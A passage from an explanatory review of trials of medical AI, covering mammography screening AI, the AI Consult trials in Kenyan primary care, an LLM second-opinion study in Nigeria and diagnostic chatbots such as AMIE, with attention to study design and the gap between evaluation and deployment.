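A better algorithm was probably necessary. In the early reader test, CAD put at least one mark on 82% of the healthy cases, so sending every marked mammogram to a second radiologist would have saved little work. But none of these studies tested CAD and a modern system in the same workflow, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. A better algorithm may also help with only some cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions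 of one commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

MASAI required fewer readings because its design sent about nine in ten examinations to a single radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes an earlier attempt to replace the second reader, a trial with 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection could match two readers. MASAI instead used AI to choose which women needed a second reader.

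MASAI tested the risk scores, the marks, the choice between one and two readers and the instruction to recall the top 1% together, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the detection of more cancers. To separate their effects, researchers would need further trial groups, such as one in which two radiologists read every examination with the AI's marks. PRAIM kept two readers throughout, so its higher detection rate, if the adjustment is sound, did not depend on using fewer readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study that Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist plus AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%). Differences in workflow, software and readers may each explain part of the gap between this result and MASAI's.

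The outcome measured affects how good a tool appears. CAD did well in studies that counted the cancers it marked, and poorly in studies that followed women in routine care. In MASAI, AI was clearly better than double reading at detecting cancers and about as good when judged by interval cancers. It required far fewer readings, which would still be valuable where radiologists are scarce. None of these studies measured whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

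### The same tool in other hospitals

A hospital that buys an AI system may have different patients from those in the trials. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) describes a test of Transpara at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Many women screened at the center have had breast cancer before or have a high lifetime risk. Before introducing the tool, her team tried it on four sets of 200 past mammograms: those with cancers that radiologists had found, those with cancers they had missed, and those of healthy women with and without earlier breast-conserving treatment (surgery that removes a tumour but leaves the breast).

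The manufacturer's benchmark was for the tool to give an intermediate or high score to more than 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found. It did so for 92% of them, scoring 73% high and 19% intermediate. However, it both gave such a score and located the cancer correctly for only about 80%. In the other cases, a radiologist would have received either a warning about the right woman with the wrong location marked, or no warning. Of the cancers that radiologists had missed, 36% received a high score.

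AuntMinnie reports that the shortfall applies especially to centres with many women who have had breast-conserving treatment, but the article has no figures for the two healthy groups. No full paper appears to have followed the conference talk. DenseBreast-info states that AI performs poorly in these women but cites only the talk, so that conclusion needs confirmation. MASAI included women with a history of breast cancer, but good average results could hide poor ones in a small group.

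Ordinary screening programmes can have similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI was more sensitive than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed systematically from the old (a distribution shift), and they had to recalibrate the thresholds at which the AI flagged a case. In a workflow like MASAI's, a slightly wrong threshold would send too many mammograms to a second radiologist, or leave some that needed a second reading with only one.

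## Trials in working clinics

Researchers who test AI in a working clinic rarely have the agreed answers that come with a vignette, because many primary care patients get better or go elsewhere without anyone confirming what was wrong with them. Screening programmes, by contrast, eventually learn of many cancers they missed, because the cancers keep growing. But trials in clinics can include things that vignettes leave out, such as patients describing their own symptoms to a clinician who has others waiting. The clinician can ignore the AI's advice, and researchers can check afterwards whether patients' health improved.

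### Silent tests and random assignment

A clinic can try out an AI before it affects anyone's care by running a silent test, in which the software processes real records as they come in but staff don't see its output. Google's mammography AI ran this way at the 12 NHS sites. A silent test can show whether the software is slow, works poorly with the local records or raises too many alerts, but not what clinicians would do with the alerts.

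Researchers compare care with and without the AI, and must choose what to assign at random. The MASAI trial assigned individual women. If a trial in a clinic assigned individual patients, the same clinician would use the AI for some patients and not others, and might apply what they learned from it to patients in the group without AI. Assigning clinicians avoids this, although colleagues can still share what they learn. Assigning whole clinics reduces that problem too, but a network of 16 clinics would have only eight in each group, and one unusual clinic could distort the result.

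Assigning clinicians or clinics also requires more patients. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, planned a Kenyan trial with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. On that assumption, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 assigned individually. Even a ρ of about 0.006 is enough to have this effect.

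### A check on every visit in Nairobi

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health had already introduced in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works during a visit.

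1. The clinician fills in a field of the electronic record, such as the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
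5. The clinician keeps or changes the decision, and any change leads to another check.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. An earlier version ran when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

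From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the tool ran in "shadow mode", generating alerts that nobody saw.

Clinicians had been trained and the alerts were generally of high quality, yet in the first month both groups ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group was supposed to see the alerts. A silent test would not have revealed this problem. In March, Penda began coaching clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and told clinicians how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. These measures may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the software faster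 and revised its alerts during the first month.

### What the 16% and 13% measure

To count errors, Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know that the study involved an AI tool or which clinicians had used it. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

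| March and April | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 34.5% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The two error columns are calculated from the relative falls and the number of errors that Korom and colleagues expect the tool to prevent each year. The widely quoted falls of 16% and 13% match the paper and correspond to about 5.5 and 7 percentage points, but they apply only to the period after coaching began. In the first month, the falls were 6.4% and 4.3%, and neither was statistically significant. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

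The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement would mostly hide a real difference between the groups, so it probably didn't create this one. A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the written record. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If the AI prompts a clinician to write down a symptom that supports the diagnosis, the rating can improve without any change in care. But better notes can't easily explain every result, since the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group.

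OpenAI funded the study and selected the reviewers, and its staff were among the authors. The tool seems to have lengthened visits, which took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

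Patients' own reports are an imperfect measure too. Patients who received medicines that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that led clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make some patients less satisfied.

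An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit to a clinician in the AI group, even though AI Consult had correctly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing in several red alerts. Early in the first month, when the visit took place, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In a standalone test, this case would have counted as a success for the AI. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm.

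### Treatment failures within 14 days

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with patients' health as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and analysed 9,347 patients. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by phone on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

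Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The AI group did slightly worse before adjustment and slightly better after it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Clinicians with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic and only 90 of the 675 at another. If treatment failed more often in the clinics where clinicians with AI saw most of the patients, the unadjusted comparison would be biased against the AI group.

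Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They may be right, but the trial was too small to reliably detect anything less than a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The favourable end of the interval, 0.55, corresponds to about 45% fewer failures, so the results do not rule out a useful benefit.

The records improved again. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that the panel agreed with the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for treatment plans was similar. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, with only 315 in the antibiotic comparison.

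The headline of a 2026 news item from NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports the better ratings, while the paper's abstract emphasises that treatment failure did not fall. Both are accurate, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily assume that patients had benefited.

The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to study its use under routine conditions.

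The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's control group may have been using the tool shortly before. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which an AI-group clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, a sign that these clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If some of them joined the trial's control group and still avoided those mistakes, the difference between the trial's groups would be smaller.

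A 14-day outcome also misses some of the cases in which a second check matters most. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later. One story can't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure such rare events.

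### Better notes without better diagnoses

In the Kenyan studies, the physicians who judged the diagnoses had not examined the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues compared that kind of review with the opinion of a physician who had examined the patient. They studied 660 visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The LLM's users were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often provide most of the care in understaffed public clinics.

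1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided all the actual treatment.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms were offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if nobody had ordered them.
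5. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

The health workers' plans never affected treatment, so patients faced no risk from the AI. For each patient, the study could also directly compare two plans by the same health worker. But this design meant the study could not measure any effect on patients' health.

After the model's comments, health workers changed their tests in 33% of plans, their diagnoses in 41% and their prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little improvement. They found a missing diagnosis in about 43% of plans both before and after the comments. The share with a missing medicine fell from 38.3% by 2.5 percentage points, and the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. (These ratings come from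 450 patients at most, because in the first weeks an error had made physicians always read the original plan first.)

The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with symptoms and a positive test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Health worker ordered a test, before AI | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Health worker ordered a test, after AI | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
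| Positive but health worker ordered no test, before AI | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Positive but health worker ordered no test, after AI | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

The AI led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests. For anaemia, they ordered about 24 more tests among 449 patients and found one more case. Testing 24 of the untested patients at random would have found two or three cases on average. The AI therefore increased anaemia testing without directing the tests to the patients who needed them.

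Three academic physicians, who had the notes and test results but had not met the patients, judged the revised plans more favourably than the treating physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues gave them 59 cases, chosen mainly because the treating physician had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a large change. The share of plans in which the academics found an error was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the treating physicians' ratings showed a drop of 3.6 points, which was not significant. Rough intervals for the two estimates overlap (7 to 24 points, and −6 to 13), so part of the disagreement could be chance.

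A note can improve while the diagnosis stays wrong, as in this invented case. A health worker records a woman's fever and headache, suspects malaria and prescribes a drug. The AI recommends a malaria test first, plenty of fluids and a follow-up visit, and the health worker adds all three. Anyone reading the note would prefer the new version. But the woman also has pain when she urinates, which the health worker never asked about, so neither the AI nor a reviewer can find it in the note. The physician who examines her does ask, and sees that both versions miss a urinary tract infection.

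Missing symptoms explain only part of the result. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but not nearly enough to bring the health workers' plans up to the physicians' standard. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

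The physicians who saw the patients also failed to order tests for most cases of anaemia and urinary tract infection. The academics had more training, but the study doesn't show which group was right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have recognised long-term risks that the treating physicians underestimated, or the treating physicians may have known that particular patients were unlikely to keep up an ambitious treatment.

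The better ratings in Kenya may still reflect better care. The Nigerian health workers received the AI's comments after the consultation, so they revised their plans using only the information they already had. In Kenya, AI Consult can raise an alert while the patient is still in the room, when the clinician has time to ask another question or take a temperature. But the Kenyan reviewers, like the academics in Nigeria, could judge only what the clinician had written down.

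### An audit of public chatbots

Raman and colleagues cite the Nigerian study as evidence of an evaluation–deployment gap, alongside a 2026 *BMJ Open* paper by Tiller and colleagues. The second paper is a different kind of study, in which researchers put questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). They asked ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026).

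The audit is useful evidence about what people may read when they ask a chatbot about health. But no patient or clinician used the answers, and the researchers did not compare a benchmark score with performance in practice, so the audit can't measure how much accuracy is lost when people use the AI. It is a standalone test with different questions from the usual exams. It shows that a chatbot can do well on one set of questions and badly on another, which is a good reason for caution.

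### Faster answers, equal accuracy

Certified software doesn't necessarily make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises Kremer and colleagues' preprint on the ALLIANCE trial. In the trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult cases in rheumatology (diseases of the joints and immune system). One group consulted Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system, and the other used conventional search tools.

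| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by about 11 points with the software and about 12 points with ordinary search tools, so the software had no visible advantage.

Yesil Science concludes that such tools speed up confident mistakes. The results also support a more favorable interpretation, since doctors reached the same accuracy in less than half the time. Care could improve if doctors spend the two minutes they save examining the patient, but if they use them to see more patients, they will make more mistakes per day at the same error rate. The trial reportedly also found overconfidence and excessive reliance on the AI, which would make those mistakes harder to catch. It tested performance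 on set cases, so it can't show what happens during a consultation.

### A chatbot that interviews the patient

Google's AMIE talks to patients itself. In 2025, Google researchers tested a supervised version in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. AMIE could ask about symptoms but could not give individual medical advice. It then drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a plan for a primary care physician, who could edit them and made the final decision. Two control groups, one of physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the actors under the same restriction. AMIE's work received better ratings. But the restriction suits a chatbot better than clinicians, who normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients, so the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians.

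A later study used real patients, 100 adults who chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a US academic medical centre. A supervisor watched each conversation live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers also collected patients' and clinicians' opinions and checked whether AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one that later appeared in the patient's record.

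The study had no control group of patients who went to their appointment without using AMIE, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care. The clinicians could also see AMIE's output beforehand, which may have influenced their diagnoses and inflated the agreement between their diagnoses and AMIE's.

### When the AI joins in

| | When the AI contributes | Who can overrule or stop it | Compared with |
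|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | While the clinician fills in the record | The clinician | Clinicians without the tool |
| Second opinion, Nigeria | After the health worker's draft | The health worker, and a physician treats every patient | The same worker's first draft |
| Prof. Valmed, rheumatology | After the doctor's first answer | The doctor | Doctors with ordinary search tools |
| AMIE, actors | Before the physician | The physician, who edits the draft | Clinicians under the same restriction |
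| AMIE, real patients | Before the appointment | A live supervisor, then the patient's clinician | No control group |

These studies can't show which arrangement is best, because they differ in users, patients, software and outcomes. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between AI-first and AI-second on written cases, but those doctors had all the facts whichever came first. In a clinic, the order also affects which facts are collected. An AI that reviews a finished note can only work with what the clinician thought to ask. One that interviews the patient may ask more questions, but it can't feel a swollen abdomen, and it may lead the clinician to skip questions that already seem answered.

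Supervision has a similar limit, because a physician who reads only the AI's summary can correct a poor conclusion but may not notice that the AI never asked about a symptom. Reading the full conversation or seeing the patient again would help, but would take up much of the time the AI was meant to save. To compare the arrangements fairly, researchers could randomly assign clinicians in the same clinics to see the AI's opinion before, during or after the consultation. An independent physician would then need to examine at least some of the patients, as in Nigeria, so that the result did not depend on the notes alone.
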